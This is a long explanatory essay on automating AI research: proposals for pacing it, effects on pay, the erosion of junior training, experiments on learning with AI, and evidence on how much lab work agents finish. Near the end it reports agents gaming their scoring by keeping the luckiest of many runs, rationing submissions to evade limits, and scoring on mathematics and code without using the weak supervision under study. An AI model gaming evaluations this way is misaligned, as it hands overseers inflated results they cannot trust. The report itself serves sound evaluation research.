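Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that laboratories must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposes legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

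These proposals would preserve people's power to set limits on research and to stop it, which is a much smaller job than directing it. None of them would require people to choose individual experiments.

Competition also discourages laboratories from leaving more of these choices to people. If an expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as a model, a laboratory that insisted on human choices would in effect give up 57% of its experiment compute. *TasteVal* can't show that the gap is this large in real laboratories, but any gap gives an advantage to rivals that let the model choose. OpenAI concedes that the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. Kahn points out the same difficulty in Pachocki's position. Pachocki hopes for voluntary slowdowns but thinks the best reason to train smarter models quickly is to build defences against dangerous AI.

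Restrictions can also move research to other models instead of slowing it. In August 2026, OpenAI imposed extra security on work with its Astra model, and the computing power used for RL on such models fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A rule requiring people to direct work on the strongest model might similarly push automated research towards the second strongest.

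### What each outcome would do to pay

If people keep directing research, the best directors could earn far more. A director who gets the same results from half the experiments saves a laboratory up to $1 million a year when overseeing $2 million of experiment compute, and up to $10 million when agents let them oversee $20 million. Laboratories would have good reason to compete for such people. But if chips limit the number of experiments and each director oversees more of them, a laboratory may need fewer directors, and competition for the remaining jobs could hold down the pay of merely competent directors.

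If AI can also direct research, the usual reassurance is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from dividing work even when one is better at everything. The gain depends on how much of one task each gives up to do another, such as how many research plans an agent or a person could have written in a day spent checking results.

| | Plans in a day | Checks in a day | Plans given up per check |
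|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The agent is better than the person at both writing plans and checking results, but the person gives up less planning work to do each check. If the person does ten checks, the agent has a quarter of a day free to write five more plans, so the person can still do useful work.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the work pays well. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, or $96 for a full day. The person's ten checks replace a quarter of the agent's day, so the laboratory would pay at most $24 for them. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. The $24 maximum would fall to $12 if agents cost half as much, and rise to $240 if a chip shortage made them ten times as expensive. Managing the person could also cost more than the checks save, and then the laboratory wouldn't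 hire anyone.

The economist Pascual Restrepo generalises this in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, the economy automates all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some less essential work. Wages approach the value of the compute needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of total income approaches zero. That share can shrink without wages falling, because total income can grow much faster than wages.

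Such a ceiling could lower what laboratories will pay researchers. At the costs in *TasteVal*, a laboratory that can buy an equally good run for $282 has little reason to pay $9,123 for one. At present this applies only to choosing experiments on a fixed problem, so a researcher who is good at finding the problem to work on can still earn much more.

The ceiling also doesn't apply to work that by definition only a person can do. If a law or a laboratory's own policy required a named person to approve each large training run, no number of agents could give that approval. The job might pay very well, but a laboratory does few such runs and would need only a handful of people to approve them.

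## The view that researchers need routine work to learn judgement

Even if a laboratory needs only a few people to approve large training runs, those people must first learn to tell a sound result from a lucky one. Today's senior researchers mostly learned this as juniors, by writing experiment code, watching runs fail and working out why. A laboratory that gives this work to agents may save money for years but later have no juniors with enough judgement to promote.

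### Why junior work is also training

A newcomer who spends two days finding out why a comparison was unfair ends up with a fair comparison, but also learns what an unfair one looks like and will probably spot the next one much sooner. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) says doctoral research has a dual function, because the same tasks produce results and teach people to evaluate evidence and make independent decisions. If an agent does those tasks, it can produce the results without anyone learning these skills.

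*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) treats doctoral training as an apprenticeship in which students learn to code by debugging and learn to interpret statistical output by struggling with it. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls this "productive struggle" and argues that AI cuts the apprenticeship short when it replaces that effort.

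Researchers who direct AI systems need the skills they learned through routine work. According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), checking an experimental pipeline for subtle bugs, such as test data leaking into training, takes the same expertise as building one. If so, someone who has never built a pipeline will struggle to check one built by an agent, however good their ideas are.

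One example is Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who has used Claude for research in many fields. *The Grind Makes the Scientist* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Claude took about twenty minutes to reproduce the results of one of his papers, for which he had needed weeks to write the code. In his own field, Schwartz could tell that the results Claude called fantastic often weren't. In almost every project outside physics, he needed a specialist's help to turn a correct result into an interesting one. His judgement was best in the field where he had done the slow work, although he has also spent years reading and talking to people in that field. Schwartz writes that he still doesn't know how to train graduate students.

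### A shortage that takes five years to appear

Suppose a laboratory has 100 senior researchers, and 10 leave each year. Training takes five years and half the entrants complete it, so the laboratory needs 20 entrants a year to replace them. In year 1 it decides that agents can do much of the junior work, so it halves the intake.

| Year | Entrants | New seniors | Seniors leaving | Seniors at the end of the year |
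|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 10 a year | 10 a year | 10 a year | 100 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| 7 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 75 |

For five years the cut seems only to save money. After that, the laboratory loses about 5 seniors a year. If it notices the problem in year 7 and goes back to taking 20 entrants a year from year 8, the first of them won't finish training until year 13. By then the laboratory has 65 seniors, and an intake of 20 is only enough to keep the number there.

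The laboratory would have the same shortage if it kept hiring 20 people a year but only a quarter of them learned enough to become senior, and the shortage would not appear in its hiring figures.

A smaller intake could also be the right decision. If each director can oversee twice as much work, the laboratory may need only 50 seniors. If a tenth of them leave each year, 10 entrants are enough to replace those who leave. A cut made in 2026 would not reduce the number of seniors until 2031, three years after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher. A laboratory that expects to meet such a target has little reason to train people for the 2030s, though if it is wrong, it will find out only years after making the cut.

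### Paying for training with work

The number of newcomers a laboratory takes on depends partly on the value of their work while they learn. Luis Garicano, whose model of workers and experts came up earlier, studied this with Luis Rayo in *Training in the Age of AI*. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that their model assumes apprentices can't afford to pay for their training and can't simply promise to pay later. Instead, they earn less than the value of what they produce, and the master prolongs the training to get more of this underpaid work.

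AI raises the amount an apprentice must know to be useful, because nobody needs an apprentice for work that AI does almost for free. It also lets well-trained people produce more. Garicano and Rayo compare these two effects with an "expertise leverage ratio", the output of a fully trained graduate divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. Below that, training gets shorter, the senior has less knowledge to sell, and further advances in AI could make the career unviable.

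A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose training lasts T years, the master keeps everything the apprentice produces in that time, and the apprentice can leave at any point. A fully trained person produces X a year, and both discount future income at a rate r. An apprentice who can already produce x a year will stay only if

x ≤ X × e^(−r × years of training left)

The master teaches as fast as this allows, so the apprentice starts work at X × e^(−rT). The master's total gain, in today's money, is T × X × e^(−rT). Longer training gives the master more years of the apprentice's work, but the apprentice starts out knowing less. The gain is largest when T = 1/r. If r is 20%, training lasts five years and the apprentice starts at X/e.

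Once AI can do everything an apprentice at a given level can do, the apprentice has to start at a higher level and has less left to learn.

| Trained output ÷ starting output | Length of training | Master's gain, in years of a trained person's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 (the best length for the master) | 5.0 years | 1.84 |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 1.73 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 years | 1.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 years | 0.43 |

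The gain falls slowly at first and then quickly. If hiring and teaching an apprentice costs as much as a trained person produces in a year, apprenticeships stop paying when the ratio falls to about 1.3. A higher ceiling helps because it raises both the ratio and the value of a trained person's output.

The model fits law firms, which bill clients for junior work, better than it fits AI laboratories. A company that spends billions on chips could easily train people at a loss if it expected to benefit later.

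### Why one laboratory may not train enough people

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that employers underinvest in skills that are equally useful elsewhere, because rivals can poach the people they train. Garicano applies this to AI in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*. Firms used to accept the risk because juniors did valuable work while they learned, but AI takes that work away.

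For example, suppose it costs a laboratory $1 million to train a senior researcher, and the newcomer does $600,000 worth of work during training. Once trained, the researcher is worth $1.5 million more than their pay to any laboratory that employs them, but has a 50% chance of leaving for a competitor. The laboratory spends a net $400,000 for an expected gain of $750,000, so training is profitable.

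Suppose agents now take over most of the junior work, and the newcomer's remaining work is worth only $100,000. The net cost rises to $900,000, and the laboratory loses $150,000 on average. The laboratories together would still gain $600,000 per trainee, because one of them ends up with the $1.5 million. They would all be better off if they all trained people, but each would do even better by hiring people the others had trained.

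A laboratory can reduce the chance that staff leave, for instance by granting shares that they forfeit if they go. In this example, training is profitable again once that chance falls below 40%. But if competitors bid up the trained researcher's pay, any employer keeps less of the $1.5 million, and training becomes less attractive.

### How automation can weaken the next generation

Knowledge can be lost even if every newcomer still finds a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people as novices first and experts later. In the model, experts run projects and assign the routine tasks to machines or novices, and each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert they worked for. Because the best experts each train more than one novice, their methods spread and output grows.

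When machines take over more of the routine tasks, the best experts hire fewer novices. The others find work with weaker experts, learn less from them, and have less to pass on when they become experts themselves. Suppose each expert used to hire n novices and now hires Δ fewer. After k generations, output is the following multiple of what it would have been without the new automation:

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/n)^(−(1 − θ)) × (1 − Δ/n)^(θk)

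Here m/h is how much more productive machines are than novices, and θ is larger when a few experts are far better than the rest. The (m/h)^Δ term is the gain from using better machines. The middle term is a further gain from weaker experts who can now afford to hire novices and start projects. The last term is the loss from the slower spread of knowledge, and it grows with each generation.

Ide illustrates this with hypothetical values: machines twice as productive as novices, θ = 0.5, and a fall from 1.7 novices per expert to 1.2. After k generations, output is then 1.41 × 1.19 × 0.84^k times what it would otherwise have been. It is 68% higher at first, 41% higher after one generation and 19% higher after two. The gain is gone after three generations, and output is 16% lower after four. The example's discount factor suggests that a generation is about ten years, so the losses would take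 about three decades to outweigh the gains.

The best experts have no reason to prevent this. Many novices would pay to work with them, but the novices have no money and wages can't fall below zero. The experts therefore ignore much of a training place's value to the novice and to everyone the novice would later have taught.

Two of Ide's extensions make the outlook less pessimistic. In the first, if automation saves the best experts enough supervision time, they can run more projects and may train more novices in total. In the second, automating tasks that teach nothing does no harm. In laboratories, agents currently move files to the right disk, which probably teaches researchers very little, but they also find out why a reward stayed flat, which teaches a lot.

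Ide also cites Oyer (2006), which found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions, and that starting there had lasting effects on their research output.

### Experiments on learning with AI

This view assumes that people learn less when AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin tested that assumption in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a randomised trial with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half had access to a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

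The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. They also weren't significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot. The score gap was largest on debugging. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned more. But four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task, whereas everyone with AI did.

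Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
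| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started by asking questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People who had AI write everything and then asked questions about it scored more than twice as high as those who had AI write everything but didn't ask, and they took less than five minutes longer. The groups were small, so this result is only suggestive. People also chose their own way of working, and the curious ones might have learned more anyway.

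The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and couldn't work as an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people no longer have to think about what to ask. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

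The agent users built a better game in less time, but did much worse on questions about their own code. The difference was over 0.8 standard deviations, which would put the average agent user below nearly four-fifths of the other group. When everyone then extended their game without an agent, the agent users did only slightly better, despite starting from better code. Among people whose first version was equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at extending it.

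Novices who used the agent wrote code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but understood less of it. A laboratory could therefore hire 20 people a year and not notice that only five were learning enough, if its managers looked only at finished work.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 55 programming students took a coding test and then a quiz on what they remembered. Those with AI scored higher on the coding test (an average of 89%, against 69% for the others) but lower on the quiz (41% against 53%). The quiz gap was the same 48 hours later, so the AI users seem to have learned less to begin with, rather than forgotten faster.

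Not every experiment finds that using AI reduces learning. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a study of 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, in which an AI code generator helped during practice and made no significant difference to overall scores on tests taken immediately afterwards and a week later. Taken together, the experiments support the claim that people usually learn less from a task when they hand it over. It is not yet known whether someone who does this for five years becomes a worse senior researcher. The paper also cites a review of AI-based personalised teaching in computer science, which found that most studies lasted a single semester.

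### Fewer questions to colleagues

Newcomers also learn from the people around them. Ide cites Emanuel and colleagues (2026), who found that younger engineers at a large American company got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. If newcomers take their questions to an agent, they may miss some of this feedback.

Researchers at OpenAI are asking people for help less often. In September 2026, the company reported that daily posts had fallen in one of the main internal channels where researchers seek technical support, and that attendance at office hours had declined. As far as the company knows, the questions have not moved to another channel staffed by people.

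The fall in posts doesn't show that anyone is learning less. OpenAI didn't separate newcomers' posts from those of experienced staff, or measure private conversations or mentoring. Many of the questions were probably about broken infrastructure, where a quick answer from an agent may be enough. Senior staff who answer fewer routine questions might spend the time teaching, or on their own agents. Some Anthropic staff did report fewer opportunities for mentoring, but those interviews were from 2025.

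AI could plausibly lead researchers to teach less. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026) reports a survey of software engineering researchers in which nine respondents raised the possible erosion of research training. One expected researchers to need less help from students, because teaching them to do the work and inspect the output would take much longer than doing it oneself with AI. This is a sensible way for a researcher to save time, but it can leave a laboratory with too few people in training.

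### Replies to the training argument

If AI takes away one way of learning, it may offer another. *AI Cosmos* (2026) describes a randomised study in which 54 participants learned programming with an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot acting as a teacher, or a structured environment where they also wrote, ran and debugged code. A week later, they attempted two new problems. Those who had used the structured environment had improved the most, regardless of how much they knew at the start. Everyone in the study used AI, so the results show that some ways of learning with AI are better than others, but not how they compare with learning without it.

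A tutor of this kind can explain how a library works or why a program failed. Research taste is harder to teach, because even experienced researchers can't fully explain how they tell a promising idea from a dull one, so Ide assumes that novices have to work alongside them.

Newcomers could also run whole projects much sooner. A junior researcher who used to complete one experiment a month might direct ten, predict the result of each, and find out ten times as often whether the prediction was right. If taste comes mainly from such feedback, agents could help newcomers develop it faster, provided the laboratory gives them enough chips. Claude's estimates of how long a calculation would take were unreliable, so Schwartz learned from directing it when to let it continue and when to push it towards a better method. But he had decades of physics to draw on, which a newcomer wouldn't have.

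Zinner also describes a *Nature* study of 41 million scientific papers, which estimated that junior scientists who adopted AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner. Papers that used AI had about two junior authors, compared with nearly three on papers that didn't. Some juniors may therefore advance faster while fewer get a place on a research team. But most of the papers predate generative AI, and the study identified leaders by last authorship, so it provides little evidence of what those leaders had learned.

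The most radical reply is that the old skills will stop mattering, just as most researchers today manage well without being able to design a chip. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) takes a middle position for the social sciences. It argues that skills such as running a regression are still useful, but now for checking an agent's work. To see when an agent misapplies a statistical method, a student needs to have worked through it by hand, not just know which command to run. On this view, newcomers still need to do some routine work, but much less than laboratories used to give them.

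How much routine work researchers need depends on how long people keep checking agents' work. If AI takes over directing as well, a shortage of human directors would hardly slow research. The shortage would still leave fewer people able to tell whether AI was directing the research well, and Ide expects much existing expertise to stay valuable for that reason.

### Changes to training

Universities have begun to change how they assess and teach young researchers. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel of journal editors described postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students who handed in plausible AI-generated work that they could not explain. One panellist now uses oral examinations, debates and direct questioning to check that students can defend their work without AI. Another requires students to say which tools they used and for which parts of a project. The panel also proposed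 a short course for incoming students, followed by yearly instruction.

*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a test of such instruction at a large North American university. The university added a mandatory session on using AI for learning to an introductory computer science course and randomly assigned students to one of four versions. Brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. This is encouraging because in Shen and Tamkin's study, the people who asked AI to explain things scored highest.

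Laboratories have published much less about how they train newcomers. Shen carried out the trial as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, so at least one laboratory still gives newer researchers substantial projects of their own. Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that it had begun to explore how AI affects learning and mentoring among its staff.

A laboratory could copy the universities with little effort by asking newcomers to explain an agent's experiment before scaling it up, or to diagnose a few failed runs themselves. It could also use the time that agents save for mentoring and harder scientific tasks. *The Human Guarantee* (2026), an open letter from early-career geoscientists, warns that AI could reduce supervised practice but adds that automating routine work can free time for both.

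None of this gives an employer a reason to pay for training that may benefit a competitor. Garicano suggests that companies share the cost through industry-wide training schemes, or that governments pay part of it. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. In the earlier example, the laboratory lost an average of $150,000 on each trainee, so a subsidy slightly above that amount would make training worthwhile again.

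## How much research work AI agents finish without help

A laboratory can take on fewer newcomers without losing output only if agents can finish the work that newcomers did. OpenAI has published the most direct evidence, in accounts of its own research organisation dated 6 September and 18 November 2026. Anthropic has published judgements of whether its models could do this work, and outside tests help show how reliable both companies' figures are.

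### What OpenAI's agents finished

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 working days of agent effort for each human one amounts to only about 25 hours of running time for every eight-hour day a person works, or roughly one agent per person running around the clock. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each would produce the same ratio.

The mix of tasks described earlier is more informative than the running time, because agents are much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI also says researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks as 2026 went on, though planning was still a tiny share of agents' output in August.

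OpenAI measured success by having an AI classifier judge the outcome of agents' sessions, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It changed the method for the November report, so the figures below, as reported by EconoTimes, are not directly comparable with those in the September report.

| Delegated tasks | Period | Finished with no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
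| 2–4 hours of human work | March | 23% |
| 2–4 hours | October | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | March | 13% |
| 4–8 hours | October | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 1 August to 18 October | 79% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 1 August to 18 October | 25% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. This change can be expressed as growth in the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. The midpoints of the two bands, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks in the shorter band (odds of 0.85) and 35% in the longer one (odds of 0.54), so doubling the length multiplied the odds by 0.63. If that pattern also holds for shorter tasks, the odds reach 1, a 50% success rate, at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes.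 These estimates are rough because each uses only two data points, but they suggest that the horizon grew about 2.6-fold in seven months.

These are percentages of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) omits this condition from its headline and refers to all "tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours". If researchers delegated half of such tasks, agents would finish 23% of the total.

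OpenAI's automated research intern is meant to complete some tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month after the company said it had reached that goal, agents still failed or needed help on about two-thirds of delegated tasks that would take a person between half a day and a day. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim because its definition sets no minimum success rate, but a manager would probably expect an intern to finish more of these tasks without help.

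### How far to trust the success rates

The classifier can make mistakes, and they matter most where success is rare. Suppose it approves 90% of real successes but also 10% of failures. If the true success rate is T, the measured rate is

0.9T + 0.1(1 − T) = 0.1 + 0.8T

A measured 46% then corresponds to a true rate of 45%, because the errors almost cancel out. But a measured 35% corresponds to 31%, and 13% to less than 4%. The true improvement on the longer tasks since March would be about eightfold, not 2.7-fold. A strict classifier would instead make the measured rates too low. If it approved only 70% of real successes and no failures, a measured 46% would correspond to a true rate of 66%. These error rates are invented, but they show that the small March figures are the least reliable.

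OpenAI's September report also left out every task whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Explaining why a model got worse at following instructions, for example, often has no clear outcome. The resulting figures cover only research work that can be checked, such as fixing a crash, and agents probably do best at that kind of work.

OpenAI warns that agents could appear to improve just because researchers change what they delegate. Suppose a team gives its agents only two kinds of task, monitoring runs and writing inference code. If monitoring makes up a fifth of the tasks, the overall success rate is 0.2 × 79% + 0.8 × 25% = 36%. If it grows to half, the rate rises to 52%, even though the agents haven't improved at either task. Monitoring did grow quickly in 2026, but researchers also began to delegate harder work, which would lower the rate. It therefore isn't clear whether changes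 in the overall rate overstate or understate the agents' improvement.

Even the 79% success rate for monitoring needs careful interpretation. If nine in ten runs go smoothly, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 90% of the time but would never catch a fault. A laboratory would want to know how many real problems the agents caught and how often they raised false alarms, which an overall success rate doesn't show.

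The low figure for inference and serving code, by contrast, is easy to read as worse than it is. In the subtitle of Udinmwen's article, agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks", but some of those tasks presumably ended well after a researcher stepped in. In the September data, over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. If that split also applied in March, when agents finished 13% of such tasks alone, agents and people together were finishing at least 26%. Researchers may also step in when an agent would have recovered by itself, in which case the unaided rate understates what it could have done.

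Most of these problems affect how high the figures are more than whether they rose. The success rate doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other. Only a large shift towards easy tasks would produce such increases, and OpenAI's description of what researchers now delegate doesn't suggest one. So the improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

### Anthropic's judgement about the whole job

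A harder question was whether a model could do everything an entry-level remote researcher does, which was Anthropic's old threshold, AI R&D-4. The company decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, and it published a report that month on the risks from automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic did not publish, including its internal tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how staff used its models.

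The survey covered 16 people, too few to establish what their colleagues thought even if all 16 had agreed that the model could not replace an entry-level researcher. If 17% of the staff disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶). The main difficulty is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and a larger sample would not have solved that.

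METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had framed them poorly. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Coarse questions are a particular problem here because someone who thinks a model can do a tenth of a newcomer's job and someone who thinks it can do nine-tenths will both answer that it can't replace the newcomer.

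METR also objected that a model that can't fully replace anyone may still speed up everyone's work, so research could accelerate a great deal before the threshold is crossed. This is a serious flaw in a test of catastrophic risk. It matters less when asking whether laboratories still need newcomers, for which full replacement is a reasonable test.

Anthropic has since dropped that question from its policy, so it no longer has a formal reason to answer it. Its latest assessments compare models with the whole research staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, says the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". The same would be true of most good newcomers, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model could do an entry-level job.

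The next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November. METR (2026) tested an early version in September and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. METR based the first judgement mainly on one test, described below, and on reports from Anthropic and one of its researchers. Anthropic could edit the text, though METR approved the final version and took no payment.

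METR later saw much more of Anthropic's internal evidence. Outsiders can't check most of it, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

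The most concrete public figure from Anthropic is therefore still its estimate that Claude leads about 26% of the company's AI research and development. Campbell (2026) also reports this figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Claude did none of the measured work autonomously. This is compatible with OpenAI's 79% for monitoring runs because the two companies count different things. OpenAI counts individual tasks that ended well without help, while Anthropic rates whole categories of work. If one in five tasks in a category goes wrong, a person still has to supervise all of them.

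### Tests that come with a score

Benchmarks avoid some of these difficulties because every agent gets the same tasks and a program scores the results. *RE-Bench*, which METR built in 2024, was the first to compare agents directly with experts on realistic research engineering. It has seven tasks, including making a GPU program faster, repairing a damaged model, and using small experiments to predict which settings will suit a large one. Each agent or person gets a starting solution, up to six powerful GPUs and a way to score their progress.

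*RE-Bench*, by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared AI agents with human experts on research tasks, using 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. The agents ran on 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When both had two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

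Most of the agents' solutions were close to worthless. The agents still did well because they could produce new solutions over ten times as fast as people, and because Wijk and colleagues counted only the best of several attempts. If an agent has a 5% chance of finding an excellent solution in a two-hour attempt, sixteen attempts give it a 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% chance of finding at least one. Agents found a faster GPU program this way than any of the nine experts who attempted the task.

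Running several attempts helps only if there is a way to identify the good one. When a researcher at OpenAI delegates a task that can't be scored automatically, they get either one result or sixteen that someone has to read. An agent with excellent benchmark scores can therefore have mediocre results in a laboratory's records.

By late 2026, experts' lead on longer tasks had shrunk or reversed on some problems. On the small, well-defined problems in *TasteVal*, the best model needed less than half the best expert's computing time to reach the same result. METR's main evidence about Mythos 5.2 was its strong performance on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a task based on training a small language model as fast as possible. Models from 2025 had fallen far behind human specialists on a similar problem in the Stanford study.

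In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder*. Testing these capabilities has become more difficult, partly because of cost. To know that a task takes an expert 40 hours, someone generally has to pay an expert for 40 hours, then repeat this with enough tasks and experts to allow for luck.

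It is also unclear how well benchmark results reflect ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The rough line through OpenAI's two October figures gives an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, though this extrapolates far beyond those points. A horizon 33 times as long would be about a working day.

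Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, but part of the gap probably comes from how performance is measured. A benchmark lets the agent work until it finishes, while OpenAI doesn't count a task as unaided if a researcher interrupts it. Benchmark tasks also include everything the agent needs to know, whereas a colleague's request may depend on a conversation the agent never saw. A new employee would also struggle with such requests, at least in the first few weeks.

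Despite their faults, the laboratories' records are better evidence than the benchmarks of how much of a newcomer's work agents finish today. The benchmarks are more useful for showing what agents could do if someone specified the work properly and could score it.

### Nine agents on one research problem

The nine agents in Anthropic's automated alignment researcher, described earlier, worked under such conditions. They had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, and they closed 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. The models had only half a billion and four billion parameters, and a training run took less than two hours, so the agents could try an idea, see the score and try again many times in five days.

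The comparison with people is less one-sided than it looks from the scores. The two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent their own and worked for a combined 800 hours. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they worked 112 hours in total. At $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues later paid their human researchers, those hours would have cost $16,800, close to the agents' $18,000. On that estimate, the agents got a much better result for about the same money.

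Some of the methods were good research. One prompts the strong model, before any training, to choose between two chat answers, using several prompt wordings and both answer orders. It then estimates how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, corrects the labels and trains on them.

For example, suppose the weak model says answer A is better, and its labels are right 70% of the time. The strong model gives B an 80% chance of being better. The probability that A really is better is then

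(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.14 / 0.38 = 37%

so the method changes the label to B. This version of the idea closed 78% of the gap.

Wen and colleagues tried this idea on Claude Sonnet 4 without a clear gain. On Anthropic's production data, the strong model gave the two answers nearly equal chances of being better. If it had given B only a 52% chance in the example, the probability that A was better would have been 68%, and the label would not have changed. Preferences that weak give the method almost no information for correcting the labels.

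The agents' methods transferred better to other small problems. Wen and colleagues applied two methods that the agents had found on chat data to judging mathematics and computer code, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was much worse for code.

These checks were necessary because the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and see the score each time. One agent trained the same method from many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and used it to train the next model. Limiting submissions suppressed such tricks only when the limit was very tight, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any looser limit, the agents rationed their attempts and could still use the tricks.

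On the mathematics and coding problems, agents could score well without doing the research. They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often right, and they ran the programs to see which ones worked. Neither method uses the weak model's supervision, which was the subject of the study, so Wen and colleagues used only the chat data for the main search. A newcomer would probably have known that these solutions didn't address the research question, so the people who set up the experiment had to supply some judgement that they wouldn't normally have to write down.

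Still, this is a large part of what a junior researcher does. The agents proposed ideas, ran small tests, removed components that didn't help and shared their findings. They could also learn from failures. For example, if training broke down because the updates had become too large, an agent could see this in the logs, change the settings and try again, whereas a simpler search program would have dropped the idea.

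### The AI Scientist

In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, an attempt to automate the whole research process. A language model proposes an idea, edits and runs experiment code, draws the charts and writes the paper, and another model reviews it. Sakana AI put the cost at less than $15 a paper. The first version started from code templates that people had prepared for each topic.

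A second version, in 2025, did not need those templates. With the organisers' consent, Sakana AI submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as agreed. People had chosen which three to submit, and workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does. Sakana AI judged that none of the three met the main conference's standard.

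The system showed early on that an agent can go through every step of a project without help, but it was much weaker evidence that the project would be worth doing. The first version also often failed at more basic steps. When Joeran Beel and colleagues tested it independently in 2025, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. Agents now program much better, so that figure is out of date, but a finished paper is still weak evidence that an agent has done what a researcher would have done.

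### Which entry-level tasks agents have taken over

By autumn 2026, agents had taken over some entry-level tasks almost completely, while others still needed regular help.

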